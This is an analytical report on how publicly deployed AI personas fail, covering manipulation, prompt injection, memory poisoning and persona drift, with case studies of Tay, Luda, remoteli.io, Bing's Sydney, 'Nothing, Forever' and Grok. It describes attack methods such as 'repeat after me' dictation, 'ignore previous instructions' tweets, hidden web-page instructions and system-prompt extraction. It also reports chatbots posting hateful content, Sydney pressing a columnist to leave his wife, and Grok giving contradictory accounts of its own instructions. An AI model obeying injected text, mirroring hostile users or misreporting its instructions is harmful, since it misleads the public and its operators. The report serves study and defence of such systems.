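# Risks of a Persistent AI Persona That Replies to the Public

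## What a standing public persona is and how it can change

A standing public persona is an AI model that an operator deploys under one name and character to reply to the public for weeks or months. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from text to predict which words come next. The character usually comes from a written description that the operator gives the model. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay was a forerunner in 2016, though the company withdrew it within a day. A much-studied current example is xAI's Grok, which anyone on the social network X can bring into a discussion by typing its handle. Claude's Corner, a newsletter by a retired Anthropic model, doesn't fit the definition because staff read each essay and post it by hand, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains.

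Such a persona can go wrong in three overlapping ways. People can talk it into misbehaving (manipulation). It can treat text it reads as a command (prompt injection). Its character can also shift over time, sometimes without anyone intending it to (persona drift). The damage depends largely on where in the system a change ends up, which depends on how the system turns a comment into a reply.

### The path of one comment

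cameron.stream, in *void*, documents a complete system of this sort down to its default settings. void is an open-source persona that replies on X and on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Suppose a Bluesky user writes, under somebody else's post, "@void, is this article right?"

The comment first reaches the harness, the software around the model that gathers its input, stores its memory and publishes its output. void's harness checks for new notifications every 30 seconds and saves each one in a queue. It skips likes and reposts, but passes mentions, replies and quotes to the model. void answers accounts on a separate list, meant mainly for other bots, about one time in ten. The harness then fetches up to 40 posts above the comment, up to ten levels of replies below it, and any images in the thread.

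Next the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads when it writes one reply. The context usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and in most deployments defines the persona. Memory and the thread follow. void's context always includes three blocks of notes, one about the mood of the network, one about the users it has met and one, named void-persona, about its "evolving personality". The model can also search old conversations and an archive, and open web pages, such as the article in the question.

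Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes context as a finite resource, because models recall details less accurately as it grows. When the history gets too long, harnesses commonly use compaction, in which a model writes a shorter summary that replaces the original.

The model now writes its reply or declines to. If it declines, void's harness files the comment in a separate folder. Some operators check replies at this point, using anything from an automatic filter to a person who reads every one. The harness then publishes the text. If another user answers later, the harness fetches the thread again, and the persona's input now includes its own earlier words. According to void's developer notes, *CLAUDE.md*, the harness saves the thread, the context and the model's full response for each mention on X, so the operator can later reconstruct what the model had read.

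Most of these exchanges are short. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to October 2025. The most common length was three turns, though a few threads ran to as many as 4,000. In a separate sample of 169,137 requests and replies, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once. So a persona that has been online for six months has typically had many brief conversations, and its continuity depends on what the system carries over from one to the next.

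### Five places where a change can persist

A persona is most exposed to outside influence in the conversation itself, because anyone who posts in the thread adds to what the model reads. Changes there should be brief, but compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary, can carry them forward. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested models in long programming sessions and found that measured drift changed by an average of −0.03 across 169 compactions, within the ±0.08 range set in advance as equivalent to no change. On average, then, compaction did not remove the drift. A chatty public account may behave differently from these coding assistants.

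Long-term memory consists of notes or records that the harness saves and puts back into later contexts. Memory poisoning means planting text there to affect later replies, including replies to other people. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents, kept an agent's whole history in one database shared across users and apps. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) reports an attack in which text planted through the chat service Discord changed how the agent behaved towards a user on X. According to *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), the effect lasts as long as the memory does. Stored text can also disrupt replies without an attacker. void's documentation mentions a fault in which the summarising model treated old search results from the archive as live instructions, and historical material took over current replies.

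Only the operator's staff can normally edit the system prompt and the harness code, but their mistakes reach every conversation at once. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced one such mistake in a personal agent called Paul. The harness supplied Paul's description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a two-turn check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 while the conversation history stayed intact. With the fault reproduced, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one failure, such as the agent treating Paul as somebody else, and nothing in the visible conversation would have revealed the cause. None of the 20 sessions with a persona anchor, a persona description that the harness supplies again during the run to keep the model in character, showed a failure.

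The weights are the numbers inside the model that it learns in training. A comment doesn't change them when the model replies, but it may later if it is used for training. X tells its users that, unless they opt out, it may share their public posts and Grok conversations with xAI for training. A comment could therefore affect the weights, but the policy doesn't show how much any particular comment matters.

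The last place is the public record, which consists of the persona's published replies and the screenshots, news stories and jokes about it. In July 2025, users asked Grok for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI could not edit the meme, so it added an instruction to Grok's prompt not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's explanation of the incident and the new instruction.

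A persona's public record can also influence later models that are trained on it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaviour raised them. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. However, the team had deliberately increased the share of such text, whereas one persona's posts would make up a tiny fraction of an ordinary training set.

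| Place | Who can alter it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Anyone who can post in the thread | Until the text leaves the context, or longer if a summary keeps it |
| Long-term memory | The model, where it writes its own notes; users whose words the harness stores; anyone with access to the database | Until someone deletes or overwrites the record |
| System prompt and harness code | The operator's staff | Until the next edit |
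| Weights | The developer, through training; the public indirectly, where its posts become training data | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Public record | Anyone who can publish or copy | Indefinitely, since copies survive deletion |

Rollback means restoring the model, system prompt, memory or harness to an earlier version, which is possible only if someone saved that version. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that after compaction, the original messages can be recovered only if the system stored them. The public record cannot be rolled back because it has no earlier version to restore.

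### Manipulation, prompt injection and persona drift

An invented persona will serve for the examples. A ferry company runs an account called Pip, a cheerful deckhand who answers questions about sailings.

**Manipulation** means using ordinary conversation, such as flattery, provocation, role play or persistence, to get the persona to act against its character or its operator's rules. For example, a passenger tells Pip that it is the only honest voice on the water and coaxes it into calling a rival line's crews drunkards. After Grok posted hate speech in July 2025, Elon Musk said it was "too eager to please and be manipulated", as quoted by PolitiFact. Manipulating a persona takes little technical skill. Among Grok replies that an automatic classifier had flagged as toxic, Migliarini and colleagues found two recurring patterns: users asked Grok to play a character, or they swore at it and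 Grok replied in the same tone.

**Prompt injection** is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. It is direct if the attacker sends it to the model, and indirect if the model finds it in content that it reads. For example, somebody asks Pip to comment on a linked news story, and the page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to announce that all sailings are cancelled. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker puts a command into a database field meant for data, and programmers can stop it because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't keep them apart; it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Operators can make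 injection less likely and limit its effects, but David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it.

Games and injected instructions are hard to tell apart. For example, readers disagree about whether a comment such as "from now on you are a pirate" is a game or an injected instruction.

**Persona drift** is the movement of a model's behaviour away from its assigned character over time, with or without an attacker. After a summer of banter with a few regulars, Pip answers everybody sarcastically, though nobody intended this. The subject of conversation alone can cause drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations and found that they stayed close to their default assistant character when discussing coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like exchanges and philosophical ones about AI. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*,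 Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with simulated students and found that supplying the full persona again cut the estimated rate of drift by 35–38%, though none of their methods stopped it entirely.

To detect drift, researchers use drift probes, fixed questions that they ask at intervals, comparing each answer with a baseline. *SPASM* (2026) turns the comparison into a number. A separate program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the drift at turn *t* is the cosine distance between the embedding of the current answer, *r*ₜ, and that of the answer from before the conversation began, *r*₀:

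Driftₜ = 1 − cos(emb(*r*ₜ), emb(*r*₀))

A result of zero means the two embeddings point in the same direction. A large value shows that the answer has changed, but not who or what changed it.

That last question gets difficult when the three risks combine. Suppose Pip has already grown sarcastic over the summer. A regular dares it to rank the worst passengers, and it does. The regular then links to a page with a hidden instruction to save a rule that late passengers are idiots, and the harness stores it. The next morning, a stranger who has missed the boat asks about a refund and gets an insult. Deleting that reply would leave the rule in memory, and Pip would still be sarcastic even if the rule were deleted too. Real events can also have mixed causes. A statement from Grok's account about the July 2025 posts, which Willison (2025) also reproduced, attributed them partly to lines in the system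 prompt that had led Grok to match the tone of a thread and reinforce leanings users had already brought out.

### How a public persona differs from a private chat

On a public account, the person who leads the model to respond badly can be a stranger to the person who reads the response, whereas in a private chat they are usually the same person. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests to Grok were replies in existing threads, so its input can include posts by people who never addressed it and may not know it is there. An operator can block abusive users but can't choose who takes part in every thread.

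Attackers can also learn from one another. A successful prompt sits next to the reply it produced, and anyone can copy it, vary it and try again. In Grok's case they can read some of the defences too, since SpaceXAI, as xAI's page on the code-sharing site GitHub now names the company, publishes the account's prompts. (So can outside researchers, who would otherwise have to take the company's word for what it changed.)

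Some platforms may reward attacks. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents post. Of the attacks that its pattern-matching software detected, 31.9% were social engineering, which is close to manipulation as defined here, and 3.7% were prompt injection. On average, attack posts scored about six times as high as other posts, but four posts with more than 585,000 points each account for much of that average, so it is a poor guide to how a typical attack scored. People may also respond to attacks differently than AI agents do.

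Bobek and colleagues report that Grok's replies typically reach small audiences. Migliarini and colleagues identified 0.09% of the replies they collected as toxic, a figure they treat as a lower bound because X may have removed the worst examples before then. Although most replies are harmless and few people read them, a bad one carries the persona's name and can be quoted later, as several are in the *@GrokSet* paper.

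### Kinds of evidence

Incident reports show that a failure can happen, but their first explanation of the cause is often wrong. In Paul's case, Fraile Navarro initially suspected that repeated automated messages had worn the persona away, but could not reproduce the failure in 46 attempts with the description in place. Further experiments, which changed one condition at a time, traced the failure to the missing description. Experiments like these can establish causes, but they usually cover short periods, and Fraile Navarro did not test long ones. Attack tests are experiments that measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers thought to try. Field runs, in which a persona operates in public for months, cover long periods but rarely have a control, a second copy of the persona run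 over the same months without the users or the software change under suspicion.

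## Incident reports: Tay and other public chatbots, 2016 to 2023

For most purposes, the record of public chatbots going badly wrong starts with Tay. Microsoft released it on Twitter (now X) and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later. The usual summary, that users taught it to be racist, is at best partly right.

### Tay, March 2016

The main primary source is *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published two days after Tay's launch. Microsoft already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. Lee described Tay as a first attempt to find out whether something similar would appeal to Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft designed Tay for entertainment and expected it to improve as more people talked to it. Lee wrote, without giving figures, that his team had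 added "a lot of filtering", run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot before the launch.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral candidate at George Mason University, used tweets and posts on the anonymous message board 4chan to reconstruct Tay's first day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of 4chan's politics section started a thread about Tay at 11:00 and baited it for nearly six hours. They got some laughs but, in Thomas's reading, did no lasting damage. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me". Instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later.

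Lee called what followed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and he took full responsibility for it. He never named the vulnerability, and *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) noted that he had not elaborated on the oversight.

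Tay came back online by accident on 30 March. It began tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, which swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Fortune (2016). Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016) attributed the flood to a loop in which Tay had tweeted at itself and kept answering. Tay also tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* quotes Microsoft as saying that Tay was "inadvertently activated" during testing. Unlike the earlier failure, this one did not require an attacker. Microsoft made the account private within minutes, and Tay stayed offline.

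Later that year the company released a more guarded successor, Zo, which ran until 2019. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes how Zo shut down conversations about politics and religion. If a user persisted, Zo left the chat with a line such as "im better than u bye".

### Did users teach Tay to be racist?

Users taught Tay something only if their words changed something that outlasted the exchange, such as a stored phrase or the model's weights. What Tay learned should then have appeared in replies to people who hadn't asked for it. Much of what made Tay famous was dictation, in which it repeated a user's words on request, and that doesn't meet this test.

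The Verge searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were messages users had told it to repeat, according to the copy of its report at Zeus News. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, goes further and concludes from a review of tens of thousands of tweets that the cause was "almost always dictation". It says so many people thought otherwise because the attackers cropped their screenshots to show Tay's last message without the command that had produced it. However, the post gives no counts and acknowledges that its published examples are not a random sample.

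BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues, but made the remark when the user said "repeat after me". Any filter on Tay's ordinary replies evidently did not apply to text it was told to repeat. Users also abused a feature that circled a face in a picture and added a caption, by giving it a photograph of Hitler.

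Nobody outside Microsoft has established why the repeat function existed. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas argued that it was a leftover rule from ALICE, an open-source chatbot whose published rules include "repeat after me" and "repeat this". The match is imperfect, because when he tried a public copy of ALICE, "repeat this" produced an echo but "repeat after me" produced only three dots.

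Thomas's original post also made the stronger claim, that the dictated text entered Tay's language system, where it could be reused and remixed. He looked for an example that same day, found none and withdrew the claim.

Some of Tay's offensive replies were not dictated by users, and Tay seems to have composed them itself. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "It was made up" with a clapping emoji. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses the Holocaust reply and warns against reading a coherent ideology into the bot. Microsoft had built Tay from anonymised public data and comedians' writing, and software that recombines phrases from public data can produce a sentence like the one about Gervais without trolls. Thomas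 thought the Gervais reply looked like an ordinary sentence pattern filled with badly matched associations. The replies could equally have drawn on something users had typed that afternoon, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

The best support for the common reading comes from Microsoft. Before the launch, its researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". After the trouble began, Microsoft linked the inappropriate responses to Tay's learning in an emailed statement quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016). But in another statement, to eWeek for *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which is closer to Lee's later account of an exploit. Microsoft did not explain in any of these statements what Tay stored from a conversation, how soon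 Tay reused it, or whether one user's words could reach another user.

Outside experts had to guess how Tay worked. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay incorporated users' text into both personal replies and tweets. He objected to calling this "learning" because he thought the system only recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words. If he was right, users could have contaminated Tay without teaching it anything in the usual sense. But he cited no inside knowledge of the system. A commenter on Thomas's blog who claimed to have worked on Tay called it "a search engine". Nobody has confirmed either account.

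The common reading was stated most firmly later, in security catalogues. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists Tay in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The version reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* describes attackers using "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, after which Tay repeated the language unprompted to "innocent users". This is essentially the claim Thomas had withdrawn, and the entry gives no example of such a reply. An earlier version, preserved in a mirror at Hack Liberty, also describes poisoned training data. Its only listed source is Lee's blog post, which does not mention training data.

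One reason not to dismiss the catalogue entirely is that people with access to the facts may have approved the wording. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced that Microsoft and MITRE were releasing the catalogue's forerunner together. But they published no evidence for the wording. Even so, a memorandum by the Israeli think tank INSS (2026) still lists Tay among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from.

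Users certainly can corrupt a bot that learns from chat. Thomas quotes a hobbyist whose own chatbot turned racist within a day or two, and who found in the logs the one vitriolic user responsible. Months later it still produced the occasional racist remark. Similar logs from Tay would show whether the same thing happened there, but Microsoft has not released them. On what is public, users made Tay publish racist text, mostly by dictating it, and nobody has shown that they changed what it would have said to anyone else. (Some later developers do train models on public conversations.)

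The common reading also draws blame away from the operator. A Future of Life Institute commentary observed that people tended to blame the trolls and overlook the designers, who had built a bot that couldn't withstand them. A command that publishes any stranger's words under the persona's name without safeguards is a design fault, whether or not Tay learned anything.

### Luda, 2020 to 2021

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda had a different fault from Tay's, although the two cases looked similar. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 in the character of a 20-year-old student. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that it had more than 750,000 users within three weeks. The chats were private, and the public saw the failures through screenshots. In one, a user mentioned lesbians and Luda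 replied that it really hated them and that they looked disgusting.

The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) reports that Kim Jong-yoon, chief executive of Scatter Lab, denied any repeat of Tay because Luda did not immediately apply users' conversations to its learning system. South Korea's privacy regulator later published findings consistent with his account. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of the messaging app KakaoTalk. Luda then chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. It could therefore insult a minority on its first day, without any influence from trolls, by selecting a sentence that someone had once sent in private.

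Scatter Lab had tested for this. Kim said in an interview with 채 (2021), *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the company ran a six-month pilot with some 2,000 people and compiled a list of banned words from their conversations. Some 820,000 people then used the service and found many ways around the list. Kim also pointed out that a harmless sentence can become discriminatory in context. A list of banned words would not catch "I don't like that person," for example.

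The company suspended Luda on 11 or 12 January 2021 (accounts differ). Within days it announced that it would discard both the database and the conversation model (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). Restoring an earlier version would not have helped, because the offending material had been there from the start. In April the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, for eight breaches of privacy law. A civil suit over the same data led to a judgment in June 2025, which is under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

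Luda returned on 27 October 2022 with a model that wrote new sentences instead of selecting existing ones, a detector for abusive users and a system of penalties. In the company's own test, 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

### remoteli.io, September 2022

The remote jobs site remoteli.io ran a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to post cheerful replies to tweets about remote work. Users didn't need to bait the bot, because its harness put the operator's instruction and the stranger's tweet into the same context.

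On 15 September 2022, Twitter users began manipulating a bot that replied to tweets about remote work. They mentioned remote work in a tweet, then told the bot to ignore its previous instructions and do something else. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica reported the next day that hundreds of people had joined in. The bot tweeted that it was responsible for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. It also revealed its original instruction, which was to respond with a positive attitude to remote work and to write as "we". The researcher Riley Goodside had publicised this kind of attack days earlier, and Simon Willison had just named it prompt injection.

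The bot went offline that evening. Like "repeat after me", the trick let strangers publish through somebody else's account. But there was no specific command to delete, because any wording that redirected the model would work.

### Bing's Sydney persona, February 2023

Microsoft opened a chat version of its search engine Bing to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Users soon extracted the code name in its system prompt, Sydney, which became the popular name for the character that emerged in some chats. In the best-known chat, which lasted about two hours, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose asked the chatbot about its hidden desires. It eventually said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

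In an explanation published on 15 February, the Bing team wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes mirrored the user's tone. This is persona drift within a single conversation, combined with some manipulation by users. Roose had deliberately pushed the model away from search, so his transcript cannot show which replies came from drift and which from manipulation.

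Two days later Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. The company said the limits would have little effect on most people because only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day on 21 February, and to 30 and 300 by June.

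The limit made sense if long chats caused the hostile replies, but Microsoft published no comparison of short and long chats. The limit also gave persistent users fewer attempts to provoke such replies, so an improvement wouldn't show whether shorter chats or fewer attempts had helped. Some hostile replies also drew on text that Bing found on the web. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had posted Bing's confidential rules on Twitter. When he asked Bing for its opinion of him, it found his posts through a web search and called him a potential threat. Clearing the context wouldn't prevent this kind of reply, because the model could look up the same posts again.

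### "Nothing, Forever", February 2023

"Nothing, Forever" was an endless parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that Mismatch Media, a small studio, had streamed on Twitch since December 2022. Language models wrote the dialogue. On 6 February 2023, the lead character, Larry Feinberg, made transphobic and homophobic remarks in a stand-up routine, without any reported involvement from the audience. Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days.

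The studio initially blamed a switch between versions of GPT-3. It said that Davinci, the version it normally used, had suffered an outage, so it had switched to Curie, an older and less capable version, to keep the show on air. It later added that it had mistakenly believed OpenAI's moderation system was checking the text. The weaker model may well have made such a routine more likely, but the lack of moderation allowed the routine to reach the stream, and Davinci had also been running without moderation. The show returned in March with moderation in place.

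| Case | What the public could write to | What failed | Time to withdrawal | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Public and private messages; possibly stored text, which Microsoft never clarified | An unguarded repeat function; some offensive replies of unknown origin | About 16 hours | Permanent shutdown; a more restricted successor |
| Luda | Private chats | A reply database that contained offensive messages; a short list of banned words | About 20 days | New model, abuse detection and penalties after 21 months |
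| remoteli.io | Tweets that the harness put beside the instruction | The model followed instructions in tweets | Same day | Bot taken offline |
| Bing's Sydney | Private chats; web pages that Bing could search | Character shifted in long chats; some replies drew on posts about Bing | None; turn limits after 10 days | Turn limits and a cleared context |
| "Nothing, Forever" | Stream chat, with no reported part in the failure | Backup model and missing moderation | Same day, by Twitch | Moderation added; return after about a month |

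### What incident reports leave out

All five cases became known because somebody found the output shocking or funny enough to share. *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho et al., 2022) shows how this can distort the evidence. It draws on 639 screenshots of chats with Luda, collected from a Korean fan forum in the first eight days of January 2021, and warns that users' choice of what to upload probably biased the sample. In 104 of the screenshots, the user's attitude in the chat didn't match the title of the post; typically, the user was affectionate to Luda and then mocked it in front of the forum. A reader who saw only the chat would misjudge the user's intentions. Screenshots can also be fake. Kim claimed that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots of Luda were manipulated or composites, though he had an obvious interest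 in saying so.

A slow change that shocks nobody is much less likely to be reported than a sudden failure. A persona that became slightly more flattering every month might never make the news, so a list of incidents will overrepresent sudden failures.

The reports also don't include enough data to calculate a failure rate. Tay posted 96,000 tweets, but there is no count of how many were offensive or how many users dictated. For Luda, The Asia Business Daily's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* gives a total of 70 million conversations by early January 2021, but no count of bad replies. That total does help put later safety figures in context. If Luda had sent just one reply in each of those conversations, at the 99.56% safety rate measured for the new Luda, about 308,000 replies would still have been unsafe.

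The public explanation of an incident usually comes from the operator, which has the logs and a reputation to protect. Lee's account of a "coordinated attack" on Tay was accurate as far as anyone can tell, but he emphasized the attackers and did not name the repeat function. Mismatch Media omitted the moderation error from its first explanation, and outsiders know about the error only because the studio corrected itself. Luda is the only one of the five cases in which a regulator published detailed findings about how the system worked, but that regulator was investigating the use of personal data. Nobody with comparable powers published an inquiry into why Luda had insulted people.

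## Incident reports: Grok's reply account on X, 2025 and 2026

Grok has replied to the public on X since March 2025 and has publicly failed several times. After the worst episode, xAI published the instructions it blamed for the failure, which Microsoft never did for Tay. This makes Grok an unusually well-documented case of a persistent persona failing, although xAI's explanations leave out a good deal.

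### How the account works

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) gives "is this accurate?" and "is this real?" as typical requests to @grok. The answers are often under 450 characters long. The model uses the post and the thread around it, and can also draw on live posts elsewhere on X. Bobek and colleagues studied a sample that begins on 7 March 2025, the day X added the account. They found a median response time of 2.68 minutes and a median audience of 44 views. Their classifier labelled only 0.4% of requests as harassment.

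Few people see any one reply, but the account posts a great many. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. In a sample of 100 posts, the Grok account's verdicts agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's API did about as well as the humans. The reply account's prompt or harness may therefore make its answers worse, though the account may also have run a different version of the model.

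The account's misbehavior has three main possible causes. Staff may have edited the system prompt, the harness may have given the model text that nobody meant it to have, or users may have written something that prompted the misbehavior. News reports often conflated these causes, and xAI and Musk sometimes did too.

### May 2025: an edit to the prompt

The Grok chatbot had a similar scandal before the reply account opened. In February 2025, users asked it who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning, which revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and had made the change without approval. Babuschkin said xAI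 reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out.

The next unapproved edit affected the reply account itself, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, or about a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match. One reply that Czopek quotes, to a question about a pitcher's pay, didn't mention baseball.

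People with nothing in common asked about unrelated subjects and got replies about the same subject, which suggests that somebody had changed an instruction that applied to every conversation, rather than that users had pressured Grok into these replies. CNBC also got the same replies using several accounts.

xAI confirmed the edit late on 15 May, in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full. Someone had changed the prompt to make Grok give "a specific response on a political topic", and had got round the company's code review to do it. xAI announced three measures:

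- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could see and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor replies around the clock and catch what automated systems missed.

The statement named nobody and didn't quote the added sentence. Without that sentence, outsiders can't tell why an instruction about one political topic dominated replies about baseball. The statement also didn't cover another reply from the same month, in which Grok said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Nobody outside xAI has established what caused that reply.

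Grok's own explanations did not help establish what had happened. On Wednesday it told users that it "was instructed" to discuss white genocide, and on Thursday it told CNBC that it had not been programmed to promote such ideas. CNBC noticed that in some of the earlier replies, Grok had cited X posts and news stories about its strange behaviour and inferred from them that somebody had probably adjusted its programming. Part of the apparent admission was therefore based on other people's reports.

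### July 2025: the sixteen hours

The July incident is harder to sort out because several changes came within a few days of one another. All times here are Pacific.

- **4 July:** Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend, the company adds two lines to the published prompt. One tells Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other tells it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they are well substantiated.
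- **7 July, about 11 pm:** An update to the code upstream of the account goes live.
- **8 July, morning:** xAI's staff notice bad replies and begin to investigate.
- **8 July, 3:13 pm:** xAI disables the account, by its own timeline. It also removes the "politically incorrect" line that day.
- **9 July:** Musk calls Grok "too compliant to user prompts". xAI launches its next model, Grok 4.
- **11 July, late evening:** xAI apologises and publishes a technical explanation.

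The shutdown was more gradual than the timeline suggests. Grok kept posting images for a while after its text replies stopped, and its last public response came at 5:43 pm, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025). The round-the-clock monitoring that xAI had promised in May evidently didn't get Grok stopped quickly. Even if staff first noticed the problem just before noon, they took more than three hours to disable the account.

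The best-known exchange began when a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg described children killed in floods at a Texas summer camp as "future fascists". Grok linked the surname to anti-white activism and added "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best "deal with this problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that Grok attached the name Cindy Steinberg to a woman in a video screenshot who seems to have had no connection with the account. NPR also reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

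Nobody has published a count of such replies. Migliarini and colleagues were collecting Grok threads at the time, and the automatic classifier flagged no replies in their whole dataset as identity attacks. This is weak evidence that such replies were rare. The team had roughly halved its sampling in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours, so it would have collected only about 400 threads during the 16 hours. Many of the worst posts also soon disappeared from X.

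### What xAI blamed

According to xAI, the July update accidentally put a set of retired instructions back into the model's input. The company said it then removed parts of the instructions, compared the results, and narrowed the problem to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

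According to the company, faulty harness code restored old instructions that told the model to match the thread, and extremists had written some of the threads. The company said that the underlying model was not at fault and that its other Grok services were unaffected. It deleted the instructions, rewrote the system and retested it on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. It also promised to improve monitoring, add more checks before release and publish the new prompt.

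Removing lines one at a time is a sensible way to find which ones caused the problem, and it is more than most operators have reported doing. But xAI did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference each line made. In its explanation, xAI also did not discuss the "politically incorrect" line that staff had added on purpose over the weekend and removed on the day of the shutdown. That line resembles one of the three that xAI blamed, and both may have been in force on 8 July. Staff may have removed it as a precaution, or because it was part of the cause.

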